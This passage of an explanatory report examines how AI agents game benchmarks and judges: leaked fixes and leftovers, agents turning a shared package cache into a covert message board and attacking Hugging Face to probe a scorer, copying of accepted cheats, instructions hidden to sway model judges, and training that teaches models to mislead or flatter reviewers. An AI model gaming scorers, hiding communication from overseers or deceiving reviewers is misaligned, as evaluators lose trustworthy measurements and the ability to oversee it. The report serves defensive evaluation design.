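A leftover can help an agent without containing an answer. Jain describes a SWE-bench Multilingual task based on a 2019 bug report about jq, a tool for processing structured data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq already installed on the system, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and started searching for the solution instead of working one out.

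Cleaning the project's history would not have removed this clue. To remove it, the builders would have to make sure every program in the environment predates the fix, which gets harder as old releases stop installing on current systems.

Memory can also hold leftover results, as with the programs that passed KernelBench without doing anything. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write GPU programs. Some of those programs reused correct results left in GPU memory. This can happen because GPU software commonly reallocates freed memory to the next program without erasing it. If the scorer runs the reference program first and frees its answer, a submission that requests an output array of the same size may receive that block of memory with the correct numbers already in it.

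The scorer can prevent a submission from reading the reference answer left in memory by running the submission before the reference, or by overwriting the memory between the two runs. Neither change makes the task less realistic, since no real user would have the right answer in memory beforehand.

Leftovers like these are common. Zheng and colleagues conclude from their collection of gaming cases that most leaks of protected information came from files present in the agent's own environment. Starting each trial in a fresh environment would not have closed any of the routes they recorded, because a fresh environment is a new copy of the same package and contains whatever the builders left in the original.

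### A package store that became a message board

A fresh environment removes what an earlier agent left inside it, but does not affect outside services that many agents use. In July 2026, OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and meant to isolate them fully from one another, but they could all install software packages from the same internal store.

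METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how this store became a channel. The store did not isolate its users' activity, so an agent could see which packages others were fetching. The permissions needed to install a package also let an agent create folders in the store's cache. Agents wrote messages as folder names, and other agents read them.

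This is what Lampson called a storage channel. It was easy to overlook because installing a package looks like a read-only operation. But a cache records what its users request, so a user with no other write access can still change what it stores.

One agent started the main board on the evening of 8 July by asking for help with a task that turned out to be impossible. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. These counts omit a small part of the traffic because agents also used minor boards and METR's data was incomplete.

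Most of the agents that looked for help had good reason to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. At least some of them had no solution, because the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit was not exploitable. An agent on such a task could pass only by gaming the scorer, and hundreds of other agents were in the same position.

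Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would also check whether an agent had found the flag through the intended flaw. So they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to get past this check. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. METR judges that the attack's main purpose was to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers.

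OpenAI's scorer never made the second check, and OpenAI says that all this work therefore did not raise the agents' scores. But as METR understands it, an agent could have passed by submitting the flag worked out on the board in the first few hours. The agents held back because they believed the scorer would make the second check, and this belief also kept them working long after they had an answer that would have passed.

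Deleting the messages had already failed once. Agents had been using the same store as a message board since May, when one of them left a note during training asking for a missing file. After an outage in early July, OpenAI blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which erased the board. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to write to the store and had started another board. OpenAI says this kind of communication often starts when an agent leaves a note in an outside system as a form of memory and other agents notice it. A restriction on agents messaging each other might not cover a note that an agent leaves for itself.

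Shared stores can also make an evaluation's calculated margin of error too small. An operator who averages the results of many runs normally calculates the margin as if the runs were independent. If one agent's discovery can change the results on 198 tasks at once, the runs are not independent and the true margin is much wider.

The operator could give each run its own cache, or let all runs read from a fixed copy of the packages that no request can alter. Separate caches take more storage and make installation slower, because every run has to fetch its own packages. A fixed copy takes less storage and time but contains only the packages the operator chose to include, so an agent that needs any other library has to do without it.

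### An archive that passes on cheating

Some stores, such as a search loop's archive or the shared code folder of a team of agents, exist so that agents can read each other's work. An operator can't close this channel without giving up its benefits, so the effect of a gamed solution depends on what agents do once they see it.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by checking for that test's input and returning the expected wrong answer.

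Agents in teams could also open a file containing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, an automatic check had labelled each entry accepted or rejected, depending on whether it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

The table shows how often agents cheated in several of the experiments, all of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The set-ups differ in other ways, so small differences between rows mean little.

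| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No earlier work | 6% |
| No earlier work, but a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line stating that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised its author | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

Vaid calculates that the odds of copying were 22 times higher for a cheat labelled accepted than for the same cheat with any other status (rejected, reversed or unlabelled). But a large drop in the odds can still leave cheating common. A fall in the cheating rate from 96% to 68% cuts the odds elevenfold, from 24:1 to about 2:1, but two thirds of agents still cheat. With the automatic check, most agents copied even a cheat labelled rejected. In the experiment with an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only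 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be right. The accepted label may act as permission, and agents often cited it when explaining their reasoning. The jump from 6% to 44% in the first two rows supports this, because it came from a single sentence about acceptance, with no example to copy. The file may also show agents how to cheat, since every honest solution fails the faulty test and the cheat is working code that passes. A rejected label removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

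For a search loop, a high-scoring archive entry is much like an accepted cheat. Suppose that the loop in the sorting example writes twenty versions per round and that agents behave as they did in Vaid's teams. If 4% of agents cheat when they have seen only honest work, the chance of at least one cheat in a round is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%, so the first cheat appears in less than two rounds on average. If one test is faulty, only a cheat can pass all the tests, so the cheating version gets the highest score and the loop picks it as a parent. In the next round, about 19 of the twenty versions cheat.

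Rejecting cheats slows this down, but keeping them in the archive leads agents who see them to cheat more. If every agent in the loop sees a rejected cheat and 34% of them cheat, about seven cheats reach the reviewer each round. At one approval per 172 cheats, one gets through roughly every 25 rounds. If agents saw only honest work and cheated 4% of the time, one would get through about every 215 rounds. A single approval is too little data to estimate the reviewer's error rate reliably, but the ratio between the two figures does not depend on that rate.

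Vaid notes that nobody has yet tested removing rejected cheats from the archive altogether, though this seems better. Removal would also make it harder to use the archive to detect cheating. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers could catch its false perfect score only because the archive kept every change. An operator could meet both needs by moving rejected versions to a store that people can read but agents can't.

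Removing the version that first cheated is not enough if others have already built on it. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for copied text would not find the descendants. The operator would have to repair the scorer and score the whole archive again. Rescoring a large archive is slow, but without it, old false scores keep ranking above new accurate ones.

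A loop can also start each task with a new agent. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, even though they saw no teammates' work for that problem. The rate was 32% for agents whose first problem had come with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty file. Starting with a new agent removed most of the effect, but that agent also lacked any useful experience the notes left out.

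Warnings from other agents helped if they came early. In one experiment, after a teammate had warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat carried no label, and 82% did when it was labelled as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. For a search loop, this means checking each high-scoring version before it becomes a parent, which slows the loop.

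The experiments probably overstate the danger for ordinary tasks, because an agent could not pass all the tests honestly. In most search loops, a good honest version can compete with a cheat. Cheating also depends heavily on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and never cheated. In networks of 256 GPT-5.6 Luna agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, one planted cheater led to a cheating rate of 30% after a few rounds on one problem. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

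### When the answers are online

After Poolside cleaned the version histories, some of its agents looked for the fixes by trying to copy the original project from GitHub, where most of these projects are published. The team then blocked GitHub, but other parts of the benchmark needed it to install software. The block also stopped agents from reading the source code of libraries that their project used, which is a normal part of programming. Adams and colleagues still found the block effective for the SWE-bench family, although agents continued to look for solutions in other places, including web archives, another code-hosting site, and package registries, which distribute finished releases of software. Not all of these attempts succeeded.

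Cursor measured how common such searches are by having an auditing agent read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 in its most intensive setting. The agent, which did not know which attempts had passed, concluded that the model had found the published fix on the web in 57% of all attempts and in the version history in 9%. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it.

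The model could apparently have solved most of that 63% without looking up the answers. It passed 87.1% of tasks, and retrieved fixes account for about 55 percentage points of that score. But when Cursor sealed the history and restricted the network, the score fell by only 14 points, to 73.0%. This estimate could be off in either direction. The restrictions may also have blocked legitimate research, which would exaggerate the effect of cheating, and some routes to the answers may have stayed open, which would hide part of it. Jain gives no error rate for the auditing agent.

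Cursor sells access to coding agents and promotes its own benchmark, so it has some interest in casting doubt on public ones. But its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, at 20.7 points, and Jain says the company does not treat the model's standard score as reliable. The gap was under one point for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Models also tried to game the tasks more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

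An agent searching for a fix can also find test material that was meant to be hidden from it. Jain describes one agent that came across a copy of SWE-bench on the web that included the hidden tests and the reference fix. Another obtained the hidden test files and wrote the exact error message they checked for into its code.

In the entity-resolution task in Terminal-Bench 3, an agent found the hidden labels online and downloaded them. The task allowed network access, and the agent submitted its file through the only permitted route. Zheng and colleagues point out that the agent had crossed no boundary in the system, so the run could be identified as gaming only by judging what the downloaded files were. That judgement depends on the task, because the same web page may be legitimate evidence in one task and an answer key in another.

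Benchmarks that test web research can't avoid this problem by switching the web off. BrowseComp asks agents for facts that are hard to find online. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model had tried 18 times to recover the benchmark's answers instead of finding the facts, and had succeeded twice. That is too few to change a score much, but the number will grow if agents get better at recognising which benchmark a question comes from.

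Agents can also leave information on the internet for later agents. OpenAI gives a made-up example that it calls highly representative of what it saw in training. An agent requests a web address that contains an answer to one question and a plea for help with another. A shared index page stores the address, and other agents can read it there. Starting each run in a fresh environment does not remove such traces, and the operator can't delete them if someone else owns the page.

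Cutting off the network is the surest remedy, but it makes many tasks impossible. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent must download a YouTube video of a computer game and write down the moves made in it. An agent built on GPT-5.4 used the same connection to look for the reference solution on a site about speedrunning (finishing games as fast as possible). Adams and colleagues add that searching the web is a vital skill for an agent, so a benchmark that forbids it no longer measures how the agent will perform in use.

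Cursor blocks all network access except to an approved list of package registries, so agents can install libraries but can't search for solutions. The registries could still leak the fix, because the project with the bug may also be a package, and its later releases contain the fix. Poolside had seen an agent try to download another release of the package it was repairing. An operator could make the registry hide every release published after the bug report, though someone would have to set this date for each task.

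Benchmarks can also use tasks whose answers have never been published. Cursor prefers this for its own benchmark, which it builds from private code, because agents can then use the web as they would at work. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks or check the scores, so they have to trust the company that runs the benchmark. The tasks also stay private only as long as no agent, employee or customer puts them online.

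Poolside also tried forbidding the behaviour by adding a sentence to each SWE-bench Pro task that told the agent not to use online solutions or copy from other parts of the project's history. In early tests on the model most prone to gaming, this reduced the problem but did not end it. Adams and colleagues think a clear rule also makes it fair to penalise an agent that breaks it.

It is hard to write a clear rule for tasks that reward research. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent must recreate a program that draws a picture by simulating rays of light. While researching similar problems, an agent found a well-known short program of this kind on its author's website. That program had inspired the task but was not its solution. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, since recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is a central skill in software engineering.

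## Can an answer sway the model or the person who reviews it?

Suppose the agent now has to summarise research papers, and a model judge or a person scores each summary. The score may depend on the summary's tone, length and apparent confidence as well as its accuracy. The agent controls all of these, so isolation protects less here than with any other kind of scorer.

A model judge may rate a text higher for a surface feature, such as length or neat formatting. It may also mistake part of the text for instructions from the operator and follow them instead of grading the text.

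### Surface preferences

Model judges built on older language models often favoured an answer because it came first or because it was longer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured how much of this bias remains. They asked seven language models to pick the better of two answers to the same question, then asked again after making an irrelevant change: they swapped the order of the answers, padded one with extra words, rewrote it in an emotional tone, added an invented citation, or claimed that most people preferred it. A judge sometimes changes its verdict when given the same prompt twice, so they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed for that reason.

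Swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the five models from 2026, which include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The figures for the two models from 2024 were 37 and 21. None of the newer models clearly favoured an answer that was said to be preferred by most people or written by a famous model.

The newer models still reacted to presentation, but mostly by marking answers down. All five chose the better answer less often when it was padded, although the oldest model had rewarded padding. An emotional tone or an invented citation could also make the better answer lose. In one set of pairs, where both answers were correct but one was clearer, the newer models chose the clearer answer 94% to 98% of the time at first, but only 77% to 84% after the researchers added padding or emotion to one of the two.

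Some of those changed verdicts may be right. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may also have made them less clear. A judge also has good reason to distrust an invented citation. Lukassen and colleagues say that only tests with real citations could show whether judges are wrong to disfavor them.

An agent gains nothing by adding a feature that the judge marks down, so these preferences are harder to exploit than the old ones. They can still make a search loop discard good versions that have the feature. For example, if the judge marks down summaries with citations, the loop will drift towards summaries without them, which are harder to check.

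The preference for a position may also persist on longer texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that on one data set, GPT-5.2 changed its verdict in 55.6% of pairs when the two answers swapped places, compared with the 50% expected from a judge that chose at random.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports more favourable results. It compares 21 judges and finds the least position bias in frontier and reasoning models. It measures this bias as how far one position's share of wins is from half. The bias was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, so one position won about 69% of the small model's comparisons. But a judge that wrongly favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in equally many others would score zero, so a low score does not prove consistent verdicts.

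Operators can deal with position bias by having the model compare each pair of answers in both orders and counting a win only if the two verdicts agree. This doubles the number of comparisons. Biases from length and tone have no equally simple remedy, because length and tone are part of the answer itself.

A search loop may need a very large number of verdicts, so cost matters. Typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text, are a cheap alternative. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them and found that a typical judge from 2026 costs 37 times as much. All eight were biased by position and tone. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

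Some of these models are also swayed by a claim that most people preferred one answer, which the newer language models mostly ignore. The claim changed 6% of verdicts for the language model Qwen3.8-27B, but 26% and 27% for two decision models built on it. The researchers put the claim outside the answers, so an agent might have less success with a claim inside its own text.

Smaller effects can also sway a search loop that ranks versions by probability. In the tests of order, tone, citations and claimed majorities, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts without changing the verdict. Such a shift could still decide which of twenty similar versions the loop keeps.

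### Text that the judge takes as an instruction

AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark on which a model judge compares a system's answers to 805 requests with those of a reference model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a system that gave the same irrelevant answer to every request. Its win rate was 86.5%, while the best verified system at the time had 57.5%. Both figures include an adjustment meant to stop long answers from winning too easily. This adjustment helped the short constant answer, which had a win rate of 76.9% without it.

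The constant answer won by imitating the layout of the form in which the judge received the answers, so the judge treated a forged comparison as the real one. Answers containing self-praise or a request for a high rating, which the researchers tried first, won less than 1% of comparisons. A handwritten version of the forged comparison had an adjusted win rate of 76.8%. The researchers then improved it by trying small random changes and keeping those that worked better on the judge. They tested these changes on other, public requests, so they never needed to see the benchmark's own requests.

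The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so this result is weak evidence about current models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested several ways of inserting instructions, also on older judges. These methods succeeded 25% to 46% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and up to 73.8% against an open model.

Newer models can be vulnerable too. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models review 898 papers submitted to AI conferences. They then added a hidden instruction to give a positive review at the top of each paper. A special font made the instruction look like a copyright notice to human readers, but software still extracted it as text. The instruction raised a substantial share of the low-rated papers to acceptance-level ratings. The effect varied sharply between model families, so an operator has to test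 the particular model used as a judge.

An operator could defeat the font by giving the judge an image of each page, so that it sees what a person would see. But an instruction in plain sight would remain, and an agent that submits text directly does not need a font. A strict format, like the one for the list of applications in OSWorld, cannot keep the instruction out either, because the instruction is an ordinary sentence like the rest of the summary.

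### Why selection favours whatever wins approval

People can also be misled, even by a system that uses no language. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an algorithm that learns a task from human choices. A person watches two short video clips of the system's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The algorithm works out a reward that explains these choices, trains the system on it, and shows the person more clips. In one experiment, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

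At some point the robot's hand happened to be in a position that looked like a grasp, the evaluator approved, and training made such positions more likely. This happened without the robot having any concept of a camera or of deception. The evaluator couldn't tell a real grasp from an apparent one in a single flat picture, so the reward was the same for both.

The same thing happens whenever a process selects by approval. Suppose a judge's score for a summary is the sum of two parts, one for accuracy and one for everything else that pleases the judge. If the parts vary independently and follow bell curves, the average share of a winner's lead that comes from accuracy is

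σ_Q² ÷ (σ_Q² + σ_B²)

where σ_Q is the standard deviation of the accuracy part and σ_B that of the rest. Say these are 3 and 4 points. The best of twenty summaries will then score about 9.3 points above average, but only 3.4 of those points come from accuracy.

The winner is still more accurate than the average summary, but accuracy becomes harder to improve as the search goes on. If σ_Q falls to 1 while σ_B stays at 4, accuracy accounts for only 6% of the winner's lead. The winner may be less accurate than average if the changes that raise its score also reduce accuracy, for instance because the judge scores summaries higher when they omit qualifications.

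*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that models trained against a biased judge may learn to exploit its biases instead of improving. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw something like this happen by accident while training a language model to answer questions, with another model as the judge. The trained model's answers suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (short pieces of text). It had stopped solving the problems and wrote only stock phrases that might open a solution, which the judge kept accepting as correct.

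The researchers then tested ten nearly empty answers, such as stock opening phrases and single punctuation marks, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them.

| Model judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for one answer on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
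| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. The table also shows that an accuracy check on normal answers can miss a judge's tendency to accept nearly empty ones. Qwen2.5 72B agreed with human graders on normal answers almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted two thirds of the nearly empty answers.

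### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same effect extends to human reviewers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models on people's preferences. The researchers used it to train two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

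People then judged whether the output was correct, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after this training. For the passages, 35 reviewers recruited online had three minutes per question. For the programs, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Reviewers earned more money for correct judgements. The passage model had two versions, one trained on the general preferences of chatbot users and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments.

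| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted | Reviewers' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Reviewers approved the outputs more often, although the outputs barely became more correct. In the second row, reviewers were wrong more than half the time. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The untrained model sometimes started out defending one option and ended up defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot.

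Wen and colleagues trained the models on automatic substitutes for human judgement, because using the reviewers' own verdicts would have been too expensive. The trained models also misled real people, which suggests that the substitutes shared some of the reviewers' weaknesses. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the outputs did become more correct, and the wrong ones misled reviewers far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training in general.

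The evidence is weaker for programs than for passages. The program experiment had only ten reviewers, and the rise in their error rate just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each of the passage experiments). Both models were also small by current standards. A more capable model might earn approval more easily by being right, but its wrong answers might also be harder to detect.

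### The withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something is wrong with a reply, but users sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this an early assessment, and it did not isolate the effect of each change.

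The release process had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tried the new model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and the automatic test results also looked good. None of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released it. The company later said this was the wrong decision.

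A second measurement can confirm a false improvement if it depends on the same preference as the first. OpenAI trained the model partly on whether users liked its replies and then tested it on the same thing, so flattery raised both results.

### Reference answers and panels of judges

Giving the judge the correct answer, so that it only has to compare, is not a sufficient safeguard. Every judge that Zhao and colleagues tested had the correct answer and still accepted nearly empty submissions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, attributes this to the judges' tendency to solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the submission.

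If that is right, a judge that never sees the question should do better, and it often does. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and had the judge compare only the two answers, Qwen2.5 72B's acceptance of nearly empty answers to school arithmetic problems fell from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The researchers warn that a judge often needs the question to grade general reasoning, because the same idea can correctly answer one question but not another.

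Retraining the judge worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 graded examples and added 20,000 answers that contained only the first sentence of a solution and were marked wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this data accepted 0.1% of the nearly empty answers on average, and it agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. None of the ten test answers had appeared in its training data, so the improvement extended to new examples of the same kind. It is unclear whether it extends to other kinds of tricks, and the researchers leave open how such judges handle empty phrases at the end of a solution.

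Ordinary code can compare an answer with the reference, and a stock phrase won't make it accept a wrong answer, but it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. On a benchmark of such comparisons, a rule-based checker was right 67% of the time and the model judge o1 96%. Many tasks also have no reference answer. For example, one research paper can have many good summaries, and scoring by similarity to one of them would mark down the others.

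Operators may also combine several verdicts. Suppose a wrong answer has a 30% chance of fooling each of three judges. If the judges err independently, the answer fools a majority of them 21.6% of the time but all three only 2.7% of the time. Requiring all three to accept an answer therefore helps much more than a majority vote, though it also rejects more good work. If the same answers fool every judge, a panel is no better than one judge.

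Asking one model repeatedly does little about mistakes that it makes every time. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step before answering, then took a majority vote over five attempts. This reduced Qwen2.5 72B's average acceptance of nearly empty answers from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Because the experiment introduced both changes at once, the step-by-step reasoning may have caused the increase, but the vote did not prevent it.

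Different models may also make similar mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues found that largely the same prompts changed the verdicts of the decision models and the newer language models, with a correlation of 0.95. In the test of emotional tone, the choice of prompt explained 90% of the variation in whether a language model changed its verdict. The models came from four developers, so using several suppliers would not have made their errors independent. However, the researchers did not combine the verdicts into a panel, and some of the shared changes may have been reasonable reactions to a poor rewrite.

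Instructions inserted into a text transfer less reliably between models. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacks that worked on one open model also worked on another 50.5% to 62.6% of the time. A second judge would therefore stop a good part of these attacks. But a search loop that scores its versions with the whole panel selects for text that satisfies every judge, so figures for text aimed at one judge may overstate a panel's safety.

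### Running the work and taking more time

Running a program gives a reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on how well the program's author writes. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run the programs they reviewed, but they still accepted 47.9% of the wrong ones after the model was trained, because their tests were too simple. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After this training, the model's wrong programs passed all the tests that reviewers wrote for them, usually three to five, whereas before it they tended to fail the first one.

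The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers had to rely on their tests instead of finding the mistake in the code. The reward neither favored nor penalized unreadable code.

Running the work is therefore only as useful as the tests. For a sorting program, a reviewer could run thousands of random lists through both the submission and a slow program known to be correct, and compare the results. Similarly, for the robot hand, OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, which they couldn't do from the flat picture alone. For a summary, a reviewer can look up each claim in the original paper, but this takes much longer than reading the summary.

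Reviewers in the passage experiments were short of time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around fifteen minutes to read, but reviewers had only three minutes and used all of it both before and after training. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people with enough time can evidently do much better. However, those groups did not have to read a model's argument for the wrong option.

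Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their results don't show how much reviewers would benefit from more time. The programming reviewers spent 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs and 540 on each of the untrained model's, but they may have needed the extra 18 seconds only because the trained model's code was harder to follow.

Giving more time to the people who supply the training data may not be enough either. One version of the passage model was trained using people's untimed judgements of arguments, but it still produced the largest rise in reviewers' errors. This is possibly because the model trained against an automatic imitation of those judgements, which could be wrong where the people had been right.

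OpenAI's experience gives some support to slower review. Its expert testers spent a lot of time with each new model, and a few of them noticed a problem that users' ratings did not show. But the testers were also specialists who knew how the model was meant to behave, so they may have noticed the problem because of their expertise rather than the extra time.

Review time adds up in a search loop. If a person spends ten minutes on each of twenty summaries, every round takes over three hours. The operator could cut this to ten minutes by using a model judge to pick the best summary and asking a person to review only that one. But the person would then see the summary that was most effective at getting a high score from the model, and if the same features sway both people and models, it is also the one most likely to mislead the person.

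## How much gaming remains once the scorer is isolated?

Isolation closes many routes to a false score, though it can't stop an agent from flattering its reviewer in a summary. Three studies from 2026 help show how many of these routes it closes. For BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues worked out which recorded cases of gaming each common isolation measure would have prevented. In RewardHackingAgents, Atinafu and Cohen repeated the same attacks with different parts of an evaluation locked. Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark compares agents' behavior in an ordinary environment and a hardened one.

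### What the BenchShield corpus contains

Zheng and colleagues selected 456 runs with complete records from more than 31,000 public agent runs. Three annotators independently reviewed each one. They found gaming in 314 runs, or 69%, and divided it into 419 episodes, since an agent may try several unrelated exploits in one run.

The 69% does not measure how often agents cheat. SkillsBench and ClawsBench supplied 31,482 of the public runs but only 73 of the selected ones. The other 383 came from checks that the Terminal-Bench 3 maintainers had published. The corpus includes both naturally occurring and deliberately elicited gaming, and it counts failed attempts. Dividing 314 by 31,000 gives about 1%, but that doesn't measure how often they cheat either, because nobody labelled the remaining runs.

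The corpus is more useful for showing how agents game. Those that do usually start with honest work. The median first attempt at gaming came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. A check of only the initial environment or only the final answer would therefore miss much of what happened.

### Six isolation measures, one at a time

Zheng and colleagues list seven conditions that a trustworthy score has to meet, and they recorded which ones each episode broke. They then asked which episodes each of six isolation measures would have prevented on its own. The episodes came from 178 task packages, the bundles of files and settings that define each task, and the results were counted by package. A measure clears a package on a condition only if it would have made every recorded violation of that condition in that package impossible.

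| Condition | Effect of the isolation measures |
|---|---|
| The agent can't see protected material, such as hidden tests | A separate scoring environment cleared most packages, and hiding the scorer's files achieved most of this; an unprivileged user account cleared about half |
| The agent can't change anything the scorer controls | A separate scoring environment cleared most, an unprivileged account about half, and read-only task files a third |
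| Only the declared submission reaches the scorer | Only a separate scoring environment cleared any |
| The reported score comes from the scorer | Only a separate scoring environment cleared any |
| A crash, timeout or malformed result never counts as a pass | None |
| Logs, feedback and leftovers don't carry protected information from run to run | Only a separate scoring environment cleared any |
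| A submission that passes has done what the task intends | None |

A separate scoring environment cleared between 82% and 95% of the exposed packages on the first four conditions. Blocking network access and restricting the requests that an agent can make to the operating system each cleared only 2%. Neither limiting an agent's computing resources nor giving each run a fresh environment cleared any.

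Most exploits in this corpus used something already on the machine. The figure for network access would probably be very different on a benchmark like SWE-bench Pro, where agents often looked up the published fix online.

Even with a separate environment, not every package passed on the first four conditions, partly because some tasks have to give the agent access to where the answer is stored. In an office task, for example, the mailbox the agent is supposed to read may contain protected information. An agent can also put harmful content inside the one file it is allowed to submit.

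All of these figures are inferred from old records. Zheng and colleagues did not rerun the tasks with the measures in place, so they can say that a measure would have closed a recorded route, but not what the agent would have done next.

### Why two conditions never improved

Isolation controls who can read, change or send data. A fail-open scorer's error comes later, when it grades a submission that those controls have already let through. Suppose the scorer for the sorting program counts a timeout as a pass, and an agent submits a program that never finishes. The program arrives by the permitted route and format, and it passes whether the scorer runs on a separate machine or a shared one.

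The same applies to a weak criterion. This is the larger problem, since Zheng and colleagues report that gaming one is the most common kind of gaming in their corpus. Examples include the Lean patch that switched off the proof checker and the customer records matched with downloaded answers.

Isolation can still make a fail-open fault harder to trigger. In this corpus, a fail-open pass was usually the last step of a longer exploit. In 21 episodes, the agent first gained control of something the scorer trusted, and in 13 it first got undeclared material into the scorer's input. A separate scoring environment should block many of these exploits at the first step, but an agent that could trigger the fault with an ordinary submission would still be able to exploit it.

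### Locking the code, the data or both

Atinafu and Cohen tested two ways an agent could falsify the accuracy of a machine-learning model. The agent could change the code that calculates the accuracy or let the model train on the test data. They ran three tasks under four arrangements: with nothing locked, with only the scoring code locked, with only the test data locked, and with both locked.

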